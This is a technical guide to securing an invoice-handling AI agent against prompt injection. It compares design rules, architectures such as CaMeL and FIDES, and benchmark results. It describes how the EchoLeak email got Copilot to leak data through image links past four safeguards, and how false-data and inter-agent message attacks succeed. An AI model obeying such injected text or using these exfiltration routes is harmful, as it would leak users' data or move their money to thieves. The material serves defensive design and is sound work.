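An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally in one session should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Designers can avoid this combination by removing any one of the three. In Meta's example of an email assistant, they can let it read only mail from trusted senders, run it without real data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change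 configuration partway through, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently switching off communication before it opens internal systems.

Meta adapted the idea from *The Rule Of 2*, which the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, apply to their own code. It allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A browser engineer can often follow the rule by switching to a safer language, which takes nothing away from the user. Agent designers can't make a similar switch, because the unsafe part is the model, which Meta's rule treats as a given. Each of Meta's three properties is something customers want, so following the rule always means giving up a feature.

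The third rule, the one David C passed on, is the strictest: a model reading a party's text keeps only that party's privileges.

The rules disagree about some sketches:

| Sketch | Trifecta | Rule of Two | Party's privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mail and edits the supplier register; sends nothing | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Reads mail and files notes in a shared folder; sees no private data | Passes | Passes | Fails |
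| Reads contracts and schedules payments; reads no mail | Passes | Depends on whether the team counts supplier-drafted contracts as untrusted | Depends on the same question |
| Creates missing supplier records to clear a backlog; reads only company text | Passes | Passes | Passes if the manager who asked may create suppliers |

The sketch in the top row shows how money could be stolen without sending a message. The one below it shows a problem with applying the Rule of Two to each session separately. One session reads a stranger's email and files a note in the shared folder. A later session, which reads no mail, finds the note, treats it as company text and schedules a payment. Neither session appears to break the rule, yet the stranger's words reach the payment tool. The procedure for listing everyone who can write to a store would catch this, so a team should run it before applying the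 rule.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule at first, but later added a correction to *New prompt injection papers*. The diagram published with the rule marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, and he pointed out that this combination can do harm without private data. Whether the rule allows such a design depends on how broadly a team interprets "sensitive systems". An agent that reads mail and edits the supplier register has all three properties if the team counts the register as sensitive because a false entry costs money. If the team counts only secrets as sensitive, it will allow the same agent.

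Giving the model only the writer's privileges requires knowing who the writer is. A thief using a supplier's hijacked mailbox gets the supplier's privileges, and a contract drafted by two sets of lawyers has no single author. The restriction also doesn't stop a supplier from abusing its own rights by sending an inflated invoice. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't address, which is why the bottom row of the table passes in almost every column.

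### Harm without theft

Microsoft divides the effects of injection into data theft and unintended actions. An agent that can send mail might send phishing links to the user's colleagues, and those messages would pass the usual checks on the sender because they come from the user's account. An agent that can run commands might run the attacker's. Microsoft notes that data theft applies broadly, while the unintended actions depend on what each product can do. A team therefore has to make its own list of them by going through its tools and considering who would gain from each change a tool can make.

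The risk from changed records is easy to underrate because many of the changes look trivial. Suppose the invoice agent can't touch bank details but can correct a supplier's phone number. Clerks confirm new bank details by calling the number on record, so a thief could get the number changed in March and send the false bank notice in April.

Companies usually cannot undo a data leak, but they can reverse a changed record if they notice it in time. Requirements to *record* help them do this. If the register keeps the old value, the new value and the message that prompted the change, a clerk can see in April that the phone number is a month old and came from an email.

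### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that they could still get data out of it by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open or click on anything, and only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email.

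Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta, though the third was hard to see. It had access to private data, since it could fetch whatever the employee could. It took in untrusted content, because outside mail was among the material it searched. It could also send data out, even without a tool for sending mail, because its answers appeared in a browser, and browsers automatically load images from whatever address the page gives. If an answer included an image with a secret in its address, loading the image would send the secret to whoever ran the server.

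Microsoft had anticipated much of this. Four safeguards stood in the way, and the researchers got past all of them:

| Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links from answers | The filter missed some of the formats in which a link can be written |
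| A list of domains from which the page may load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| References to the sources of an answer | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

The classifier is a probabilistic control, so its failure is no surprise. The link filter and the domain list are ordinary software enforcing fixed rules, and they failed because their rules were narrower than the requirement. The requirement was that nothing in an answer reaches an outsider, but the domain list only limited images to loading from dozens of listed domains. Meeting the requirement would have meant checking what every service on those domains could do. A deterministic control guarantees only its own rule, so a team has to compare that rule with the requirement in its record.

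Aim Labs reported the problem privately in January. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repair work to April, the full fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Ravia, no setting could have protected them before the fix. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft in a production system, but the only known extractions are demonstrations by researchers.

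Microsoft reportedly made two changes to Copilot. Copilot now strips the relevant link formats and images out of incoming outside content, which blocks a known technique. Customers can also stop it from using outside messages in some contexts, which removes one part of the trifecta but makes Copilot less useful because some of those messages matter. Willison observes that vendors almost always respond to such leaks by closing the way out. That is the easiest repair for a finished product, but by default it leaves private data and strangers' text together in one context, so an attacker only needs to find a way out that nobody has thought of. Microsoft itself mentions a very narrow one, in which an outsider who can observe whether an agent has called a tool learns one bit from each call or absence of a call.

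A team at the design stage has more options than Microsoft had with a product that over 10,000 businesses had already adopted. Ravia calls the fault a *scope violation*, meaning that an email from outside made the model draw on data from inside. Aim's remedy is a guardrail product that it sells, and customers should weigh that against its own researchers' report that they easily bypassed Microsoft's guardrail. The design requirement is that outside text and internal files must not share a context from which anything can leave. Several architectures meet this requirement, with different trade-offs.

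### Putting a price on repeated attempts

Suppose the first sketch of the invoice agent receives 20 hostile emails a month, 1% of them succeed in changing a supplier's bank details, and each success costs $40,000. Over a year there are 240 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. The expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $40,000 = $8,000 a month.

The alternative is to remove the AI system's ability to change bank details. Clerks then make each change and phone the supplier to confirm it. If there are 15 changes a month, each takes 20 minutes and a clerk's time costs $50 an hour, the total is $250 a month.

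| | Success rate 1% | Success rate 0.1% | Power removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 91% | 21% | 0% |
| Expected loss a month | $8,000 | $800 | $0 |
| Clerks' time a month | none | none | $250 |

A filter ten times better still costs the company more than the clerks do. To break even, it would have to hold the success rate to about 1 in 3,200, not counting the price of the filter. The zero in the last column covers only theft through the agent; a thief can still try to fool a clerk.

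These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker doesn't adapt. The 91% depends on independence, but the $8,000 average loss doesn't, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. If each month's 20 emails are copies that succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success in a year falls to about 11%. The average loss stays the same, but it now comes from a 1% chance each month of losing $800,000.

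Both figures depend on how attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their attempts. According to the summary in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers beat every defence in a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund. A thief who emails a company learns less from each failure than those attackers did, so 90% is probably too pessimistic for the invoice agent. But a 1% rate measured on a fixed set of test emails is little better than a guess at a persistent thief's success rate.

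Even the number of attempts is uncertain, because one message can contain several. The EchoLeak attack used one long email with sections on many office topics. Retrieval systems split long texts into pieces and search each piece separately, so the email had many chances of being retrieved when an employee asked a question.

The company will probably notice the first theft and react, so losses won't keep accumulating at the same rate. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs can reveal it early. That justifies a requirement to log and review failed calls.

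Removing the power avoids these uncertainties, because a team that withholds the tool doesn't need a success rate, which nobody can measure before the system exists. But removal isn't always worthwhile. If the agent can change the language of a supplier's letters, and a wrong entry costs $5 to correct, the expected loss at a 1% success rate is a dollar a month, which is too little to justify having clerks make the changes instead.

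### Deciding not to use a language model

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that schedules payments falls outside that advice. A company may decide to accept more risk than the agencies would, but not using an agent should be an option from the start, and choosing it is a valid result of threat modelling.

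The decision to use a model is usually about parts of a task. OpenAI, which sells agents, compares an employee, ordinary software and an agent on the same invoices. Ordinary software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them, while an agent can interpret correspondence and work with incomplete information. A model is therefore worth using only where the input varies. Suppose that 2,500 of the 4,000 monthly invoices arrive as files in a standard format. Ordinary software can read those and match them to purchase orders. A model could read the other 1,500, which arrive as free text and scans, and fill in a short form for each. Clerks would still handle changes to bank details.

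The company is protected because the model can only fill in the form. Giving the model fewer invoices doesn't by itself make the company safer. Thieves can choose the format of their emails, so all 20 hostile messages a month will still reach the model.

After all these cuts, the model may not be worth having. If a clerk needs three minutes to type in an invoice and one minute to check a form the model has filled in, the model saves 50 hours, or $2,500, a month on the 1,500 invoices. If the system costs more than that to run and maintain, the company should leave the typing to the clerks.

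Refusing the agent is also risky, because clerks who find the typing tedious may paste invoices into a chatbot that the company doesn't control. Help Net Security cites IBM research from 2025 in which organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use paid $670,000 more per breach. Bad management could explain both the unapproved use and the higher costs, but the correlation is still a good reason to ask the clerks before deciding. The team should put the decision in the same records, with an owner, the reason and the conditions for reopening it, such as a doubling in the number of free-text invoices. Then, if someone proposes the same agent next year, the team won't have to work out again why it said no.

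## Choosing an architecture that limits what injected text can do

Withholding a tool closes only the attack paths that use that tool. A team can close many more by deciding which component reads untrusted text and which component acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The agent's output counts too, so an answer violates this principle if it contains a link that leaks a secret or text that will mislead another agent later.

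The researchers, who come from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent obey this rule with current kinds of language model. They describe six patterns for building narrower agents that resist injection. Each pattern prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

### Six patterns

In the *action selector*, the model turns a request into a choice from a fixed list of actions and never sees the result. A furniture shop's chatbot, for example, might send a customer either a link to their last order or a link to the password page. Text hidden in the shop's data can't influence the model because it never reaches the model. A customer can still word a request to make the model pick the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for that customer to trigger.

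*Plan then execute* lets the model see tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of calls. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another call, but it can change what the email says. The plan itself can also allow too much. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan allows it only to search for files and move them, which is enough for an injection to put private files on a public drive.

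*Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a narrow answer, such as a number or a yes or no. Ordinary software, or a second model that receives only these answers, then combines them. In the researchers' example, an agent finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a real invoice, and the file can't affect how the agent treats the other files. The second model then sends the email, and it must attach the files without reading them, because otherwise the malicious file would reach a model that can send mail.

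Willison proposed the *dual model* pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the *orchestrator*, stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$VAR`, and the privileged model handles only the name. When it calls the email tool with `$VAR` as the recipient, the orchestrator fills in the address. An injection can still corrupt the stored value. If the quarantined model has private data in its context while it drafts a reply, the injection can also hide that data in the draft.

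*Code then execute* extends this by having the privileged model write a whole program before any of it runs. The program can contain loops, conditions and calls to quarantined models. A request to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday needs this flexibility, since nobody knows in advance how many emails the agent must send.

*Context minimisation* deals mainly with malicious users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query, and software then deletes the message from the context. The model writes its answer from the query results alone, though the customer can still distort the query.

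| Pattern | What it blocks | Tasks it rules out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Injections in anything the tools return | Any task in which the model must read a result | Developers write every action in advance |
| Plan then execute | Tool calls outside the plan | Tasks in which one result decides the next step | A planning step |
| Map-reduce | One document affecting the handling of another | Comparing or summarising free text across documents | A model call for each document |
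| Dual model | Untrusted text reaching a model that has tools | Carrying out requests found in the text | A second model and the orchestrator |
| Code then execute | Changes to the program | Tasks nobody can program before seeing the data | Long outputs, an interpreter, and an exact description of what each tool returns |
| Context minimisation | The user's message shaping the final answer | Answers that respond to the user's own words | Very little |

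Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reasoned through ten case studies and ran no experiments, so the drawbacks given here are estimates based on how each pattern works. They recommend combining patterns because no single one covers every threat.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti and colleagues turned code-then-execute into a working system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in two and a half years and that this paper was an exception.

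Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent to pay today's invoice from Harlow Paper, an invented supplier, if it matches the order. Suppose also that the payment software takes an account number, as in the company's earliest design. CaMeL's privileged model might write this program:

```
mail  = read_mail(sender="Harlow Paper", date="today")
form  = quarantined_model("Find order number, amount, account", mail)
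order = find_order(form.order_number)
if form.amount <= order.amount:
    schedule_payment(account=form.account, amount=form.amount)
```

The work then goes as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. No one has opened the email yet.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software for a cut-down version of the Python programming language, runs the program line by line.
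3. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in the three fields. It has no tools, so an injection can do nothing at this point except change what goes into the fields.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. A value calculated from other values inherits all their sources, so it marks `form.account` as coming from the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the sources of the arguments against a policy. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the supplier register, this payment fails the check. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

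The interpreter therefore keeps the record of sources that the model itself can't keep.

The program and the policy stop different attacks. An email that tells the agent to forward the company's contracts fails because the program contains no line for forwarding anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that only trusted information, such as the user's request, determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can still decide which branch of the program runs. In the example, an email that gives a low amount makes the `if` condition true, and the program's author allowed for that. But an email that gives a false account number doesn't alter the program, so only the policy can stop it.

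The privileged model also has to write code that handles results it hasn't seen. Like CaMeL's developers before them, Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add an exact description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a modest job that a team does once for each set of tools. It gives companies buying tools a reason to prefer those with documented output.

CaMeL also took much longer to run than other defences when *ToolFence* (2026) compared them using the same model. *ToolFence* attributes this to CaMeL's programs, which are usually longer than an ordinary choice of tool.

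### CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark

Most tests of these designs use *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It puts an agent in four simulated environments and gives it ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. The agent's tools return data in which the testers have planted injections, each with its own goal. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals:

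| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

A full run pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. Predefined checks test whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The first result gives the *utility*, usually measured without any attack, and the second gives the attack success rate.

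CaMeL's first evaluation, as Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise it, found much better security than defences based on prompts or on filtering the list of tools, at a fairly modest cost in utility. Their own test in 2026 covers five models, but one of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. They rebuilt AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passes work to two to four specialist agents, and they ran CaMeL without any data policies. The attack success rates were:

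| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | CaMeL also between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, every attack that succeeded exploited the messages between agents. The coordinating agent treats a website's text as untrusted data but then includes it in a message to a specialist agent, whose privileged model reads the message as its user's request. In one demonstration, all three agents ran CaMeL, and a line planted in a database of job applicants still made the system email the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by splitting each message into instructions and values from tools. The specialist's privileged model cannot read the values, and the interpreter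 rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. A company that divides its invoice agent into several agents would need to split their messages in the same way.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that a good enough model makes the architecture unnecessary. They note that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and that attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model in larger tests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version of the benchmark in which another model keeps rewriting the injections after seeing which ones work. They tested ten defences on five models, and CaMeL was the most effective overall.

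False data is a bigger problem for the argument that good models are enough. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, added 108 attacks to AgentDojo that give the agent no new instructions. They make it mistake a stranger's text for trustworthy data, such as the name of an email's sender, and the agent then does the user's task with the wrong facts. With GPT-5.2 and no added defence, AgentDojo's ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the false data succeeded 49.1% of the time. The architectures helped to varying degrees:

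| Design | Success rate of false data |
|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% |
| Fixed plan (a system called IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies, normal mode | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with policies, strict mode | 0.0% |

The normal mode did badly because of a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value, the software lost the record of where the value came from, so the policy check had nothing to act on. The test therefore can't show how well the normal mode would work without the bug. The strict mode also tracks indirect influence. If a program pays an invoice early whenever the email says it is urgent, the email can cause the payment even if none of the payment's arguments come from it. The strict mode treats that payment as dependent on the email.

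Strict mode stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. Choi and colleagues had also extended the policies to cover the final answer to the user, which may explain part of the drop.

### Tracking where information came from and who may read it

CaMeL's records are a form of *information-flow control*, which attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to computer-security research of the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft worked out the rules for agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) and built a system called FIDES.

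Each piece of data can carry two labels, the set *R* of people allowed to read it and the set *W* of people who could have written it. If the agent derives a text *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine like this:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

When a text is based on two sources, only people allowed to read both may read it, and anyone who could have written to either may have influenced it. Suppose the accounts clerks and Harlow Paper may read Harlow's contract, and the clerks and a competitor may read the competitor's. Only the clerks may then read a text based on both contracts, so ordinary software can stop the agent from emailing it to either supplier. The *W* label records who may have influenced each value, much as the map listed who could write to each store.

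Two policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the call and its arguments are based entirely on trusted data. The second allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is in *R*. A team can relax the first policy for a particular argument, for example by letting a message's text come from a web search while still requiring its recipient to come from trusted data.

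If an ordinary agent uses trust labels, reading one untrusted email makes its whole context untrusted, and it can't take any consequential action for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by replacing only the untrusted parts of a tool's result with variable names, so the model might still see an email's date and sender but not its body.

When the model needs information about the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model whose answer must fit a fixed format. For example, if a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar whenever an email requests one, the agent only needs a yes or no to decide what to do next. That answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. This is too little to hold an injection, so a policy can let the agent act on the answer. The team still has to consider what the answer decides, because an attacker who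 controls a yes-or-no answer about whether to pay an invoice can still trigger the payment.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After removing misjudged cases by hand, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with policies. The last figure depends partly on their labelling, which marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance which sources attackers will use, so it will sometimes mislabel one.

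FIDES doesn't hide which tools the agent calls, so an attacker who can watch the calls may still learn a little. Costa and colleagues decided against preventing this because an agent could then use almost no visible tools after reading anything secret.

Later systems mostly try to make tracking more precise or easier to install. The survey lists NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted influence through the model as well as through ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources affected the sensitive arguments of a call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which can enforce something close to the "lethal trifecta" rule while an agent runs. FORGE blocks an outgoing email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have reached the agent's context. The attack failed in all five trials of this rule and succeeded in all five when the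 only defence was a prompt warning the agent not to leak data. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the rule can stop the attack.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes putting the rules in the databases that agents use instead of in the agents. In the invoice agent's case, the payment database would reject an account number that didn't come from the supplier register, whichever agent sent it. That would suit a company that expects to replace its agents more often than its accounts system.

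### The same invoice in three architectures

Suppose a thief emails a copy of one of Harlow Paper's invoices, with the right order number and amount, $4,800, but the thief's account number. The email contains no instruction to the agent. The clerk asks the agent to pay today's invoices, and the payment software still accepts any account number.

**Fixed plan.** The agent plans to read the mail, look up each order and schedule each payment. It follows this plan and sends $4,800 to the thief. The plan did not change, but the agent used the thief's account number as data when it scheduled the payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which helps explain why a fixed plan barely reduced the success of false-data attacks in the test by Choi and colleagues.

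**CaMeL with a policy** runs a program like the one above, but the interpreter stops the payment because the account number came from the email. It would also stop the payment if Harlow had really changed banks, so a clerk would have to phone the supplier. Without the policy, the thief would get the money, as under the fixed plan.

In a **map-reduce design with a short form**, a separate model reads each email and fills in a form that has no field for an account. Ordinary software then pays the account in the supplier register. The thief's email still triggers a $4,800 payment, but the money goes to the real Harlow Paper. When Harlow's own invoice arrives, the software rejects it as a duplicate, and a clerk finds out what happened.

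| | Fixed plan | CaMeL with a policy | Map-reduce with a form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the $4,800 | The thief | Nobody until a clerk has checked | Harlow Paper |
| Email that asks for a competitor's prices | Could succeed if the plan includes a reply | The policy on readers stops it | The model has no access to contracts |
| What the company must maintain | The plan's list of tools | Policies for every tool, and the interpreter | One form and one program |

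The company should choose map-reduce because every invoice goes through the same steps, so a developer can write the program once and test it. The program then needs only one short model call for each free-text invoice. CaMeL is useful when each request needs a different program.

The form needs strict fields. The supplier number has to exist in the register, the order number can contain only digits, and the amount has to be a positive number. Someone will probably ask for a "notes" field, because suppliers explain things in their emails. That field would let strangers put text in front of whatever reads the form next, including another agent.

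### The loss of flexibility

The obvious objection is that these designs remove the reason for having an agent. Harlow might write that it has credited the company $300 for damaged stock and ask it to deduct this from the invoice. A clerk would understand at once, and so would a capable model with the right tools, but the form has no place for the credit. The measured losses support the objection. This is how FIDES with policies compared with an undefended GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks:

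| Environment | Undefended | FIDES with policies | Tasks in which the data decides the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Ma and colleagues found that, on four of their five models, CaMeL reduced utility more than any other defence they tested. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points when they added CaMeL to each agent.

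Better models recover part of the loss. In the maintenance test, the loss fell to 13.4 points for the two strongest models. FIDES finished 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, because o1 handled the variables better. But a better model can't help with tasks that a policy is meant to block. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and Costa and colleagues count failures on these tasks as the system working as intended. Of AgentDojo's environments, banking is the most like the invoice agent's work.

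Some of the loss also comes from applying a limit where it isn't needed. Under the same policies, an ordinary agent without hidden variables finished 73% of the travel tasks, far more than FIDES did with GPT-4o. The policies let most travel tools run on untrusted text as long as no private data leaked, so hiding the text made the work harder without making it safer. Averaged over all four environments, FIDES still did about 8 points better than the ordinary agent.

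This supports answering the objection by setting limits for each task. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves to outside content. A user can specify everything ("change my address to" a given address), name the action but leave some details to a document ("pay the bill" in a given file), or leave the action open ("do all the tasks" on a web page). With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the action was open and in at most 63.9% for either of the other kinds.

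Limits on particular tools or arguments can also preserve most of a system's utility. Among the systems Ma and colleagues tested, Progent checks each tool call against a policy based on the user's request, and ROPE allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. Each reduced utility by at most 7 points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time for every kind of request. Several of these researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Choi and colleagues tested Progent independently and found that utility was 81.4% with it and 86.5% without it. However, it let through 22.2% of the false-data attacks. A team therefore has to decide which arguments matter enough for the strictest rule.

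For the invoice agent, the limits could look like this:

| Clerk's request | What it leaves to the email | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $4,800 to Harlow Paper for order 7731 | Nothing | Ordinary software does it; no model reads an email |
| Pay today's invoices | Suppliers, order numbers and amounts | The short form; accounts come from the register |
| Summarise what Harlow says about the late delivery | The content of an answer | A model reads the email with no tools and answers in plain text, without links or images |
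| Do what Harlow asks in this email | The action | The agent only drafts a proposal, which a person has to approve |

The third row gives the clerks much of the flexibility they want from a language model, at little risk, because the answer can mislead a clerk but can't move money. The credit for damaged stock fits there too, since the model can point it out and the clerk can enter it.

Ordinary software has to choose the row before any model reads the email, for example based on which button the clerk pressed. If the model chose after reading, text in a stranger's email could cause it to choose a row with a looser limit.

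The reply is weaker for a general office assistant. Ma and colleagues note that people typically give agents loosely specified requests, because the point of delegating is to avoid spelling out every detail. A company with four kinds of invoice request can write a limit for each, but an assistant meant to do whatever its user thinks of has no fixed list of requests, and each of its limits will either block work that somebody wants or leave an opening for an attacker.

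## Choosing the model, the filters and the tool connections

The invoice agent's architecture already determines what most of its parts must do, and therefore what the company should look for when buying them. The company can choose the model that fills in the short form mainly for how accurately it reads scans, because an attacker gains little by hijacking it. Resistance to injection matters much more for the model that summarises suppliers' emails and drafts proposals, because injected text can mislead the clerk who relies on its output. A company that picked one model before drawing the map would probably buy whichever had the best general score.

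### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority among the texts in the context. The developer's standing instructions come first, the user's request second, and text from emails, web pages and tools last. If a supplier's email tells the invoice agent to skip the purchase-order check, the model should ignore it because the company's instructions outrank the email. This is a probabilistic control, because the model learns the ranking in training and may not always follow it.

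Developers publish test results for a new model in a *system card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer. It resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks.

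Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, tried 1,810 attacks from its public competitions on the same two models. It estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Astra's failure rate was therefore about a third of Sol's in this test, compared with about an eighteenth in OpenAI's own. The two tests' failure rates are calculated differently, but roughly converting Gray Swan's figures to a rate per attempt still gives only a three- or fourfold improvement. A likely reason for the gap is that Astra had trained against the kind of attacker OpenAI used in its test.

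Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it more resistant to new ones. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then attacked both versions with three methods that weren't used in the training. At worst, attacks succeeded against the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and against the other version in 11. The test is small, and the researchers chose those 40 tasks because the original model was weak on them, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

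The tools that generated the attacks may have kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. A vendor who advertises thousands of training attacks should therefore be able to say how many different techniques those attacks cover.

### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting* changes how untrusted text looks so that the model can recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) covers three versions. Delimiting puts markers around the text, marking repeats a special symbol throughout it, and encoding rewrites it in a code the model can still read. The standing instructions tell the model to treat such text only as data.

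Google's engineers tested marking in an email task by inserting a special token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. Their paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), concludes that this worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection. That means the model became less likely to react to certain wording, which is a weaker result than learning to tell who wrote the text.

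In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, including spotlighting. Fixed attacks got past spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%. Spotlighting takes only a few lines of code, so the company should use it against thieves who copy attacks from the internet, but shouldn't record it as the control that meets any requirement.

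PIPETTE, a newer defence from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, has done better against attackers who adapt. It rewards the attack tool for finding techniques it hasn't used before, then trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. On the AgentDojo benchmark, ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries exploited up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. The retrained small model also finished slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%.

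These figures come from the group that built PIPETTE and concern small models, so they aren't comparable with the results of Nasr and colleagues. But they are an example of useful evidence, because they include how many attempts the attacker had and how much work the agent still completed.

### Reading a published attack success rate

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten and more than 99% with a hundred. Apparently the model kept resisting in some test scenarios and failed quickly in others. A buyer therefore can't calculate the rate for a hundred attempts from the rate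 for one, and should ask for the rates at several numbers of attempts.

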